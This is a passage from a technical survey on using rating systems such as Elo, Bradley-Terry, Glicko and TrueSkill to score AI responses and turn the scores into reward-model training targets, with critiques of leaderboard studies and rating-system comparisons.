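A response can't improve as a player can, which removes one cause of rating deflation, but turnover can still cause it. If a developer runs Elo continuously, starting every response at 1500, and each batch is better than the last, new responses take points from older ones. Responses removed from the pool keep their final ratings, so a response rated 1600 in the spring may be worse than one rated 1500 in the autumn. Fitting Bradley-Terry to the full record avoids this, provided enough judgments connect the batches.

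### Losing on purpose

Glicko-2's volatility, which makes rating changes larger after erratic results, gives players a reason to lose. Bodwin and Zhang describe how players exploited it in the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, which ranked players with a version of Glicko-2. A player first loses many games on purpose, until the system offers only much weaker opponents. Now able to win or lose at will, the player alternates between the two, which raises the volatility while the rating stays roughly level. When the player then starts trying to win every game, each win raises the rating so much that it passes the level it would have reached through honest play.

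According to *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021), the programming contest site TopCoder had the same weakness. Ebtekar and Liu designed an alternative, Elo-MMR, for contests with many participants. It estimates how well a player performed in each contest, then combines those estimates into a rating that gives less weight to unusually good or bad performances. Like Glicko-2, it lets inconsistent players' ratings move further. But Ebtekar and Liu proved that doing better in any past contest can only raise a player's current rating, so players can't raise their later ratings by losing on purpose.

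The proof assumes that the player's set of contests and everyone else's results are fixed, so it doesn't cover a player who loses on purpose to meet easier opponents, which is how the *Pokémon Go* trick begins. No formula can fully prevent this if the operator assigns opponents by rating.

A response can't play strategically, because its text is fixed before anyone judges it. The property that Ebtekar and Liu proved still matters, because judges make mistakes, and a mistaken loss should never end up helping a response. Bradley-Terry has this property, since changing one verdict from a loss to a win raises the response relative to every other response. Glicko-2 doesn't guarantee it when the judgments fall into several rating periods, because an early loss can make later wins raise the response's rating more.

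The people who supply responses or choose which ones to compare can act strategically. A developer decides which responses enter the pool and which pairs judges see, and an outside contributor may decide what to submit and withdraw. This behavior is best documented on AI leaderboards.

### Choosing what to submit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

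The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the model versions being scored are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. In one of their simulations, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the published score by about 50 points.

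In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. It argued that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also said that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that any provider could test several versions, and that new votes after release soon remove the bias.

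The 11-point figure is plausible for versions of equal quality. After 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores is on average about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true value. The 50 points in the simulation include real differences between versions, and LMArena is right that finding a better model is a legitimate use of testing. Its point about new votes is only partly right if the old votes stay in the calculation, because adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones removes only half of the bias. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

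The same effect is much larger with individual responses. Suppose eight responses are equally good and judges compare every pair once. The top-rated response typically lands about 175 points above the average and the bottom one about 175 below. A developer who pairs the two gets a label with an apparent 350-point gap that is entirely noise. The same remedy applies here. Fresh judgments of the selected pair, scored separately from the ones used to select it, give an unbiased estimate of the gap.

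Singh and colleagues also criticized how often the Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Unequal exposure makes some scores less certain than others, but it doesn't bias them if the assumptions of Bradley-Terry hold. Under the same assumptions, choosing the next pair based on earlier results doesn't bias the scores either, as long as every result stays in the data. Removing results because of how they turned out does bias the scores, since the fit can't account for the missing judgments.

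Retiring models can distort the ranking too. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the Arena had in effect stopped showing, against 47 that it listed as retired. Over time, the share of prompts in languages other than English also rose, from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the mix of tasks shifted halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking, because that model's record mostly reflected the first kind of task. Similarly, if a developer drops a response before rewriting the annotation guidelines, its score reflects only the old guidelines.

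### Near-duplicates

Private versions of one model are near copies of each other, and so are many responses sampled from one model. Adding near copies can change a ranking even if nobody's opinion changes. In the earlier example, where A beat both B and C 60–40 and B beat C 75–25, adding a near copy of C moved B ahead of A.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method for fitting rewards, Bradley-Terry with a penalty on large scores, has this weakness in general. Copies do no harm if people's preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly and the penalty is negligible, but they can do harm when preferences aren't additive, for instance because judges have different tastes.

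To correct this, Procaccia and colleagues give a response less weight the more responses there are that resemble it. In the example, C and its copy would each count as half an opponent. A's weighted total is then 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 and B's is 40 + 37.5 + 37.5 = 115, so A is first again. They proved that their weighted method limits how much a near copy can change the scores. They also tested it on answers to a single prompt, using language models to write and judge the answers. Adding copies changed the standard method's rewards much more than the weighted method's.

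The guarantee assumes that similar responses are about equally good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) expresses this as a condition that preferences change smoothly from one response to the next. Whether the condition holds depends on how the developer measures similarity. Procaccia and colleagues suggest using the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. This works well for two summaries that differ by a synonym, but two solutions to a math problem can have almost identical embeddings when one of them ends with the wrong number. A judge who notices the error will not rate them as equally good.

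## Turning ratings into training targets

Once each response to a prompt has a score, a developer has to convert the scores into training targets for the reward model. Some conversions use only the order of the scores, while others use the distances between them. Different rating systems often put responses in the same order but give very different distances between scores, so the choice of conversion can matter more than the choice of system.

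### Five conversions of the same scores

Suppose judges compare four responses once per pair, and their verdicts are consistent. A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Four rating systems give these scores, all on the Elo scale with an average of 1500:

| System | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1545 | 1516 | 1484 | 1455 |
| Bradley-Terry | 1713 | 1566 | 1434 | 1287 |
| Glicko | 1800 | 1600 | 1400 | 1200 |
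| TrueSkill | 1897 | 1623 | 1377 | 1103 |

Elo processes the comparisons once, in the order A–B, C–D, A–C, B–D, A–D, B–C, with K = 32. TrueSkill uses the same order and its usual starting values, without drift or ties. Bradley-Terry uses Newman's prior of one fictitious win and one fictitious loss per response, and Glicko uses a single rating period. All four systems rank the responses the same way, but A leads D by 90 points under Elo and by 794 under TrueSkill.

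A developer can turn these scores into training targets in five ways:

| Training target | Elo | Bradley-Terry | Glicko | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | A over D | A over D | A over D |
| Every pair | 6 labels | same 6 | same 6 | same 6 |
| Pairs at least 150 points apart | none | 3 labels | 6 labels | 6 labels |
| Probability that A beats B | 54% | 70% | 76% | 83% |
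| The score itself, for A | 1545 | 1713 | 1800 | 1897 |

Whether the developer pairs the best response with the worst or trains on every pair, the labels depend on the order of the ratings and not their spacing, so they can change only when responses swap places. In the earlier example where judges never compared A with C, Bradley-Terry ranks A first and a single Glicko period ranks B first, with C last in both. Pairing best with worst gives "A over C" with Bradley-Terry and "B over C" with Glicko. Both labels are probably right, so the swap only changes which good response the reward model learns from. If the developer trains on every pair, the two systems give opposite labels for A and B, and one of those labels must be wrong.

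**Pairs above a minimum gap.** A threshold in points has no fixed meaning across systems. A 150-point threshold removes every pair under Elo and none under Glicko. A threshold of one standard deviation of the prompt's scores keeps the same three pairs under all four systems (A–C, B–D and A–D), but it treats a prompt with nearly equal responses like one with large differences.

If the ratings give A a probability p of beating B, the developer can train the reward model as if a share p of the judges had preferred A. Training on Elo's 54% would teach the model a gap of 0.17 logits between A and B, while training on TrueSkill's 83% would teach it a gap of 1.6. Accounting for uncertainty in the ratings lowers Glicko's probability to 69% and TrueSkill's to 71%, which removes most of their disagreement with Bradley-Terry's 70%. Elo has no measure of uncertainty, so its probability stays at 54%.

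**A margin.** The developer can instead keep the label and require the chosen response to win by some margin m, a loss that Meta introduced for its Llama 2 models:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

When the reward model already scores the chosen response 1 logit above the rejected one, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has magnitude 0.27 without a margin, 0.50 with a margin of 1 and 0.73 with a margin of 2. The margin has to be in logits, so a gap in Elo points must first be divided by 174. Without that conversion, a gap of 90 Elo points becomes a margin of 90 logits instead of about 0.52.

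In regression, the reward model learns to predict **the score itself**, usually by minimizing the squared error. Every difference between the rating systems' scores therefore affects the target, including differences in the arbitrary zero point. In this example, though, much of the difference is in scale. If the developer rescales each system's scores so that the average is 0 and A scores 1, B scores 0.35 under Elo, 0.33 under Glicko, and 0.31 under both Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill.

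### Settings can change the spread more than the system does

The spread of Elo ratings depends on K and on the number of judgments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a K-factor of 4 for Chatbot Arena, while *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which ranks language models separately for each user, uses 32. In the four-response example, A would lead D by 12 points at K = 4 and by 90 at K = 32. If judges then repeated all six comparisons with the same results, the lead at K = 32 would grow to 165.

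A prior has a similar effect on the other systems. Halving TrueSkill's starting σ cuts A's lead over D from 794 to 356 points. For Bradley-Terry, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores. This light penalty suits a leaderboard with many results per model, but applied to these six judgments, it would put A about 1,320 points above D, three times the lead under Newman's prior. A developer who reports only that the targets came from "Bradley-Terry scores" omits the prior, which determines most of their spacing.

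### When the right order is enough

A reward model that only has to pick out good responses needs what Sun and colleagues call order consistency. For any two responses, the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r must agree on which is better:

$$\big(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big) > 0$$

Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward preserves the ranking of responses. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, doubling all the rewards or taking their logarithms doesn't change which one they keep.

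The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore only one way to train such a model. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that reads one response at a time and predicts whether judges chose or rejected it. The classifier's output, before conversion to a probability, serves as the reward. This reward can still put responses in the right order, though it doesn't estimate how often one response beats another.

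A reward model trained on real judgments can at best match a noisy order. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and prove that under this assumption a model that agrees with the noisy labels also agrees with the true order to a certain level. The guarantee is weakest for close pairs, which are also the pairs that two rating systems are most likely to rank differently.

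### Why spacing matters in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward. The usual objective rewards high scores but also penalizes the language model for moving away from its original behavior. If γ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\gamma},$$

where π(y) is the probability that the model produces response y. Suppose a reward model learned the gaps in the four-response example exactly, and γ is 1. Training would then multiply the probability of A relative to D by 1.7 with Elo's gaps, 12 with Bradley-Terry's and 97 with TrueSkill's. A developer could cancel a uniform stretch by changing γ, and algorithms that rescale rewards within each group of responses cancel it too. Neither adjustment corrects uneven spacing.

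Uneven spacing causes the most trouble at the top of the scale. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice much difference between them, but with γ at 1 the Bradley-Terry reward increases the probability of the better one relative to the other by a factor of ten. Wang and colleagues instead train on log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's reward. This flattens out for rewards well above the reference and reduces the factor of ten to 1.01. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed rewards gave better results than the raw ones. The transformation is particularly relevant to scores from a rating system, because comparisons give the least information about the gaps between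 responses that almost always win.

Too little separation between rewards is also a problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking can still train a language model arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the responses the language model is likely to produce all get nearly the same reward. The minimum training time scales as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3. If the differences between rewards shrink tenfold, the variance shrinks a hundredfold and the minimum time becomes about 4.6 times as long. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some, a learned reward model gave better results than the true reward because it separated the responses more.

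Elo's narrow spread isn't a serious defect in itself, because developers commonly normalize rewards before reinforcement learning, as Razin and colleagues did, and this removes any uniform shrinkage. The danger is a reward model that separates excellent responses from terrible ones but gives almost identical rewards to the responses the language model actually writes. A developer who trains only on best-against-worst pairs should check for this.

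Another option is to discard the spacing between rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its percentile among the original model's responses to the same prompt. Any two reward models that rank those responses in the same order then give the same training signal. This also discards information about quality, since the best of several poor responses can get the same percentile as the best of several excellent ones.

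### Using the strength of a preference

Few studies test whether the extra information in a score or margin improves a reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 2024 Nvidia paper by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, does so using two kinds of human feedback on the same responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, and also said which of two responses was slightly better, better or much better. Removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or had no clear overall preference left 7,118.

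"HelpSteer2-Preference" trained regression models on the ratings and three kinds of Bradley-Terry model on the preferences. The first kind ignored the strength of preference, and the second used it as a margin in the loss. The third, scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplied the standard Bradley-Terry loss by the strength, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

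| Reward model | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength ignored | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so scores this high have a standard error of roughly half a point. Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry are therefore too close to tell apart. Scaling did better than a margin, perhaps because a margin of 3 requires a reward gap of 3 logits, while a weight of 3 only multiplies the pair's loss by 3. Scaling is also safer for scores from a rating system, because multiplying all the gaps by the same factor leaves the relative weights unchanged.

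The benefit did not clearly carry over to the finished language models. The three models trained with matching versions of direct preference optimization (DPO) all scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard benchmark.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, got a different result with a much smaller model and DPO. They took margins from the differences between UltraFeedback scores. A larger reward model scored the margin-trained model's responses higher than plain DPO's 61.3% of the time. When they used the same differences as weights instead, the figure was 53.7%. The studies used different data, models and tests, so they don't settle whether margins or weights are better in general.

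Chittepu and colleagues also tried to avoid numerical scores by asking which of two preferences was stronger. They then used the current reward gap of the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one. With randomly chosen comparisons, this raised the win rate to 62.4%. The method needs only the order of the gaps, but that order can also differ between rating systems. In the four-response example, the gap between B and C is slightly larger than the gap between A and B under Elo, but smaller under Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill.

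### Which score gaps make useful pairs

A large gap makes a label more reliable, but the largest available gap is not always the most useful. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated up to 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. As the number of responses grew, the conventional method of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest generally stopped improving results or made them worse.

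To find better pairs, the researchers picked seven responses to each prompt: the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four language models with DPO on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, for 84 runs in all. The rejected response that worked best was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean, and the chosen response that worked best was the highest-scoring one or the one two standard deviations above the mean.

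For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean score with a rejected response two below it gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval, about 3 percentage points above the conventional method. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate fell to 34.6%. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests overfitting. The worst responses may be too easy to recognize to teach the model much about ordinary mistakes.

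The finding matters less for a developer with eight responses. If quality follows a normal distribution, the worst of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 is 2.7 below, so pairing the best of eight with the worst is unlikely to reach the harmful extreme. The study also trained language models directly. A reward model might benefit more from close pairs because it later has to rank responses of similar quality.

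### Regression on TrueSkill differences

*UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used TrueSkill to turn human votes on street images into regression targets. The votes came from Place Pulse 2.0, in which people compared pairs of images and said which place looked safer, livelier, wealthier, more beautiful, more boring or more depressing. TrueSkill, with its usual starting values, gave each image a mean score, and the target for a pair was the difference between the two means.

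A vision-language model scored each image on traits such as lighting or the condition of buildings. To judge a new pair, the system found the most similar pairs in its reference data and fitted a small regression that predicted their TrueSkill differences from their trait differences. It then used the regression to predict the new pair's TrueSkill difference, and called the images equal if that difference was below a threshold (0.8 points by default).

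The method predicted 72.2% of human choices correctly, averaged over the six qualities, compared with 56.7% when the researchers asked GPT-4o directly. Controls that used the same traits but one set of weights for all pairs reached at most 61.2%. The gain therefore came mainly from adapting the weights to similar pairs. The study did not compare TrueSkill targets with Elo or Bradley-Terry targets.

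TrueSkill's prior probably had a strong influence on these targets. The full dataset has about 1.17 million comparisons of 110,688 images, or only about 3.5 comparisons per image for each quality. After a single judgment between two new images, their means are 8.4 points apart under the usual prior, but would be 3.3 apart if the starting σ were halved. With the same votes, more pairs would then count as equal under a fixed threshold of 0.8. The regression targets also leave out σ, so an image with one vote counts as much as an image with many.

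### zELO: from judgments to scores to a trained model

The most complete example of this approach comes from search. A reranker is a model that reads a query and a document and returns a relevance score, much as a reward model scores a response to a prompt. *zELO* (Pipitone, Houir Alami et al., 2025) describes how the company ZeroEntropy trained two rerankers on scores fitted to AI models' pairwise judgments of search results.

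The pipeline works as follows:

1. For each of 112,000 queries, a search engine retrieves 100 candidate documents.
2. Three large language models compare one random pair of documents per query. Each says which document is more relevant or that neither is, and the pipeline averages their answers. It reverses the order of the documents half the time to limit position bias.
3. A smaller model learns to predict these averages. It can then judge many more pairs at low cost.
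4. The smaller model compares 400 pairs of documents per query, about 8% of the 4,950 possible pairs.
5. A statistical fit turns the results into one score per document.
6. The final reranker learns to predict the scores by minimizing the squared error.

The pipeline chooses the 400 pairs by arranging the 100 documents in a random ring, pairing each with its two neighbors, and repeating this with three more random rings. Each document gets eight comparisons, and short chains of comparisons connect all the documents. In tests against scores from the full set of pairs, this method was more accurate than choosing the same number of pairs at random or pairing documents with similar current scores. Some documents can still face stronger opponents than others, so ranking by win rate could give a different order from the fitted scores.

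Despite its name, zELO doesn't use Elo's sequential updates. It first describes a Bradley-Terry fit, but the final version uses a Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1 + \operatorname{erf}(s_i - s_j)}{2}$$

Here s is a document's score, and erf is a standard function that rises from −1 to 1 and has the shape of the cumulative normal curve. Pipitone and colleagues found that it fitted their data better. The choice of curve would seldom change labels based on order, but it does change regression targets. The score gap for a 99% preference is 4.2 times the gap for a 75% preference under Bradley-Terry, but 3.4 times under the normal curve. The pipeline also largely avoids infinite scores, because the smaller model outputs a probability for each pair, which counts as a partial win for both documents.

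Human judgment played a small part in the training. After the first round, the researchers looked for queries where the reranker had placed people's highest-rated document too low. They had the three language models compare that document with the one ranked just above it, added the result to the training data and repeated the process.

The larger reranker, zerank-1, beat rerankers from Cohere and Salesforce in all six subject areas of the public tests. Its NDCG@10, which is 1 when the top ten results are in the ideal order, was 0.821 on legal documents, against 0.804 for the better rival, and 0.694 on science and engineering, against 0.595. These results show that a model can learn well from fitted scores, but the paper doesn't compare regression with training on preference labels from the same comparisons, so they don't establish that regression was better. NDCG@10 also depends only on the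 order of results within each query, so it doesn't measure whether the spacing between scores was right.

### Making scores comparable across prompts

Each prompt's scores have their own zero point, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that ratings from separate fits "cannot simply be subtracted". The zero point cancels out in a preference label because the label compares two scores for the same prompt. A regression model is trained to predict each score directly, so the zero point affects its targets.

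ZeroEntropy's *Improving Retrieval with ELO Scores* (2025) explains how this can mislead a reranker. If a query has no relevant documents, the least bad one still gets a high score. If a query has hundreds of relevant documents, some of them get low scores. The company therefore had its AI judges compare across queries, asking whether one document suited its query better than another document suited a different query. It then fitted an offset b for each query, with e as the document's score within its query:

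$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \sigma\big((b_1 + e_1) - (b_2 + e_2)\big)$$

ZeroEntropy calls these comparisons "apples-to-oranges" and found them much noisier than comparisons within a query. The judges needed specially written instructions before they agreed often. Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about comparing responses to different prompts. They prove that such pairs differ more in quality on average, which should make the labels more accurate. But they assume in the proof that accuracy depends only on the size of the quality gap, not on whether the prompts match. ZeroEntropy's experience suggests that this assumption can fail.

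An absolute standard can replace the comparisons across prompts. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, first have an AI judge compare documents within each query and fit Bradley-Terry scores. The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, from whether it is on topic to whether it treats the topic in depth. The method adapts item response theory, which puts people who took different tests on one scale by means of the questions they had in common. The chance that document i passes question c for query j is

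$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_j \theta_i + \alpha_j - \beta_c)\big),$$

where θ is the document's Bradley-Terry score, β is the question's difficulty and γ is how sharply the question separates good documents from bad ones. Each query has its own offset α and stretch τ.

A judge may be more decisive on some queries than on others, so the same Bradley-Terry gap can represent different amounts of relevance. The stretch corrects for this, which ZeroEntropy's offset cannot do. In one set of benchmarks, τ was 0.86 at the 5th percentile and 2.72 at the 95th, so a fixed minimum gap or margin would be about three times as strict for some queries as for others.

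Schmidt and colleagues checked the calibrated scores against grades from 46 people. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. Because calibration always stretches scores by a positive factor, it never changes their order within a query, so labels built from best-against-worst pairs or from every pair stay the same.

The researchers used these scores to evaluate search systems, not to train a reward model. To train one on such scores for chat responses, a developer would need questions that apply to every prompt, such as whether the response follows the instructions and whether its facts are right. The judge's mistakes on those questions also affect the scores. If the judge passes confident but false answers to difficult prompts, calibration will raise the scores of all responses to those prompts.

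## What experiments comparing the systems found

Most experiments that compare rating systems run the same recorded judgments through each system and check how well the scores predict other judgments. A few also train a language model on the scores. The recorded judgments usually come from people, but they compare whole AI models. The experiments that train a model score single responses, as a developer does when making preference labels, but they use an AI judge.

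### Four systems on the same votes

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) ran Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain on two sets of human judgments. The Chatbot Arena set holds 244,978 judgments of 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The controlled set, SLAM, holds 2,858 judgments of 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model. The Markov chain follows an imaginary walker from model to model. At each step the walker picks a match at random and goes to its winner 80% of the time, and the models where the walker spends the most time rank highest.

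| System | Triples kept in order, Arena | Triples kept in order, controlled set | F1 score, Arena | F1 score, controlled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.29% | 56.67% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.24% | 52.50% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.54% | 53.33% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.38% | 51.67% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

A triple is three models where the majority prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. A system keeps the triple if its ranking puts them in that order, which a random ranking would do one time in six. The percentages for the controlled set equal 68, 63, 64 and 62 out of 120, so Bradley-Terry's lead over Elo there may be only five triples. Its lead of nine percentage points on the Arena data is more substantial. However, the measure is crude because a 51–49 majority counts as much as a 90–10 one.

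Daynauth and colleagues fitted each system to three quarters of the judgments, then used it to predict how many of the remaining judgments each model would win against each opponent. The F1 score measures how closely the predicted and actual win counts match. If a system predicts 60 wins and the model gets 50, the score is 0.91.

The researchers think Bradley-Terry had a low F1 score on the Arena data because it overestimates dominant models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. On that model's matches, Bradley-Terry scored 0.82 and Glicko 0.96. But the low score is hard to explain this way, because a standard Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and the test set, a random quarter of the judgments, should be similar to the rest. Ties could explain the error, for example if the software dropped them from the fit but counted them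 in the test.

Elo had the best F1 score on the Arena data, but its results depended heavily on the K-factor. Across 100 settings for each system, Elo's scores varied the most and Glicko's stayed steady. The best K-factor was below the usual 32. Elo rankings could remain unstable even after averaging over 1,000 orderings of the comparisons, ten times the minimum Boubdir and colleagues had recommended. At K = 3, one of the values tested, averaging over 1,000 orderings should reduce the random error from ordering to about half a point, so any models that still changed places at that setting were probably almost equal.

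The rankings agreed much better on the controlled set than on the Arena data, as the theory of balanced designs predicts. On the controlled set, the rank correlation between Glicko and plain win rate was 0.99, which for 11 models means that one pair of neighbors swapped places. The correlation with win rate was 0.98 for Bradley-Terry, equivalent to two such swaps, and 0.91 for Elo, equivalent to moving one model by four places. On the Arena data, where some models had 30 times as many matches as others, the correlation between Glicko and Bradley-Terry fell to 0.81.

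Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for the rest, and advise against Elo. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), a summary from their university, goes further and calls Bradley-Terry accurate only when comparisons are spread evenly across models. The results don't support Glicko that clearly. On the uneven Arena data, Elo predicted slightly better than Glicko, and Bradley-Terry kept far more triples in order.

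The researchers' main argument for Glicko is that a new model with a few lucky wins can rank too high under Bradley-Terry. This concern is reasonable, but it applies much more to a response with seven judgments than to the Arena models. Even the least-tested of those had 954 matches, which reduces the standard error of its rating to about 11 points. A Bradley-Terry fit with a prior also guards against lucky newcomers. The researchers attribute Glicko's steadiness across settings to the large number of matches, which let it adjust its rating deviations. Glicko would probably be less steady with seven judgments, because the starting deviation would still strongly affect the scores.

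*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which ranks language models by having them debate each other, favors TrueSkill because its scores moved less when a new model joined. DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry score rose from 1963.0 to 1981.0, while its TrueSkill score fell from 492.0 to 489.4. The scales differ, so the 18-point change may not be larger than the 2.6-point one. If the Bradley-Terry scores use the usual Elo scale, 18 points would turn an even match into a 52.6% chance of winning. If the other models' Bradley-Terry scores also rose by 18 points, the predicted win rates and the ranking would not change.

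### A wrong model can still predict best

All four systems assume that a single number per item and a fixed curve can predict who wins. Tang, Wang and Jin, who constructed the earlier example of five players that Bradley-Terry misranks, tested this assumption on seven datasets from games and sports and one of 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes.

One study split each dataset in half at random and fitted Bradley-Terry to the first half. It then fitted the second half twice, once with Bradley-Terry alone and once with the scores from the first half as extra inputs. If Bradley-Terry is correct, the extra inputs can improve the fit only by chance. This test did not reject Bradley-Terry for the Arena votes, but a version with extra inputs that can represent cycles did. Between them, the two versions rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight datasets. A further test used running Elo ratings as the extra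 inputs, to allow for pairings that depended on earlier results. With a K-factor of about 14, it also rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight.

A rejected model can still be nearly right, because with 1.5 million votes a test can detect a departure too small to affect any practical decision. Tang, Wang and Jin therefore also measured how well five systems predict. Each system predicted every result before learning from it, and its loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that result. Lower loss is better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

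| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | mElo | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju, a board game | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
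| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill had the lowest loss on seven of the eight datasets, although all three rely on the kind of model that the tests rejected. mElo, which can represent cycles, had the lowest loss only on the Hearthstone data. On the Arena votes, every system's loss was about 0.03 lower than that of a coin flip, and the best and worst systems differed by 0.0017, so prediction accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one system over another there.

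Tang, Wang and Jin explain the results by splitting the loss into two parts. The first is the loss that would remain if the system had used the best possible scores from the start. It is high when the model is wrong, for example when a system gives each player one number but the results contain a cycle. The second, which they call regret, is the extra loss from not knowing those scores yet. Regret is higher for systems with more numbers to learn. A separate win rate for every pair can describe any pattern of results, but for eight responses it means learning 28 numbers instead of eight.

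With few games, regret makes up most of the loss, so a simple but wrong model predicts better than a flexible one. The researchers confirmed this with simulated players whose results did not follow Bradley-Terry. They also used one table of win probabilities for AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft, to generate two datasets, one ten times as large as the other. The number of games per player largely determined which system predicted best. Across the real and enlarged datasets, the more flexible systems typically had high regret until there were about 1,000 games per player.

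Comparing eight responses once per pair gives 28 judgments, or 3.5 per response, which is far below that level. With so few judgments, a system with one score per response will probably predict better than mElo or a separate rate for each pair, even if some preferences really are cyclic. The result doesn't show which single-score system to use.

The Arena votes are an exception to the pattern, because mElo did no better than Elo despite the huge number of votes. Even with parameters chosen in hindsight to fit those votes as well as possible, mElo fits them almost no better than Bradley-Terry does. Cycles between whole AI models therefore seem to matter very little for prediction. Xu and colleagues similarly found no cycles among 20 models in an AI judge's averaged preferences.

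In the simulations, systems that predicted better tended to put more pairs in the right order. But good predictions for the pairs that meet don't guarantee a correct ranking of those that don't. Tang, Wang and Jin simulated 10,000 games from the five-player example, in which Bradley-Terry wrongly ranks player 3 above player 2, and resampled the games to compute confidence intervals. Player 3's interval ran from 4.18 to 4.68 logits and player 2's from 0.72 to 1.17. The intervals suggested great confidence in the wrong order because resampling can't show that the missing matches would have gone differently.

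They also proved that Bradley-Terry and win rate agree under somewhat weaker conditions than a balanced design. Some items can appear more often than others, as long as every item's opponents come from the same mix. The proof assumes that each item occasionally draws against itself, which makes little difference with hundreds of players but can matter with eight responses. For a developer, judging some responses more often than others therefore does less harm than giving different responses different kinds of opponents.

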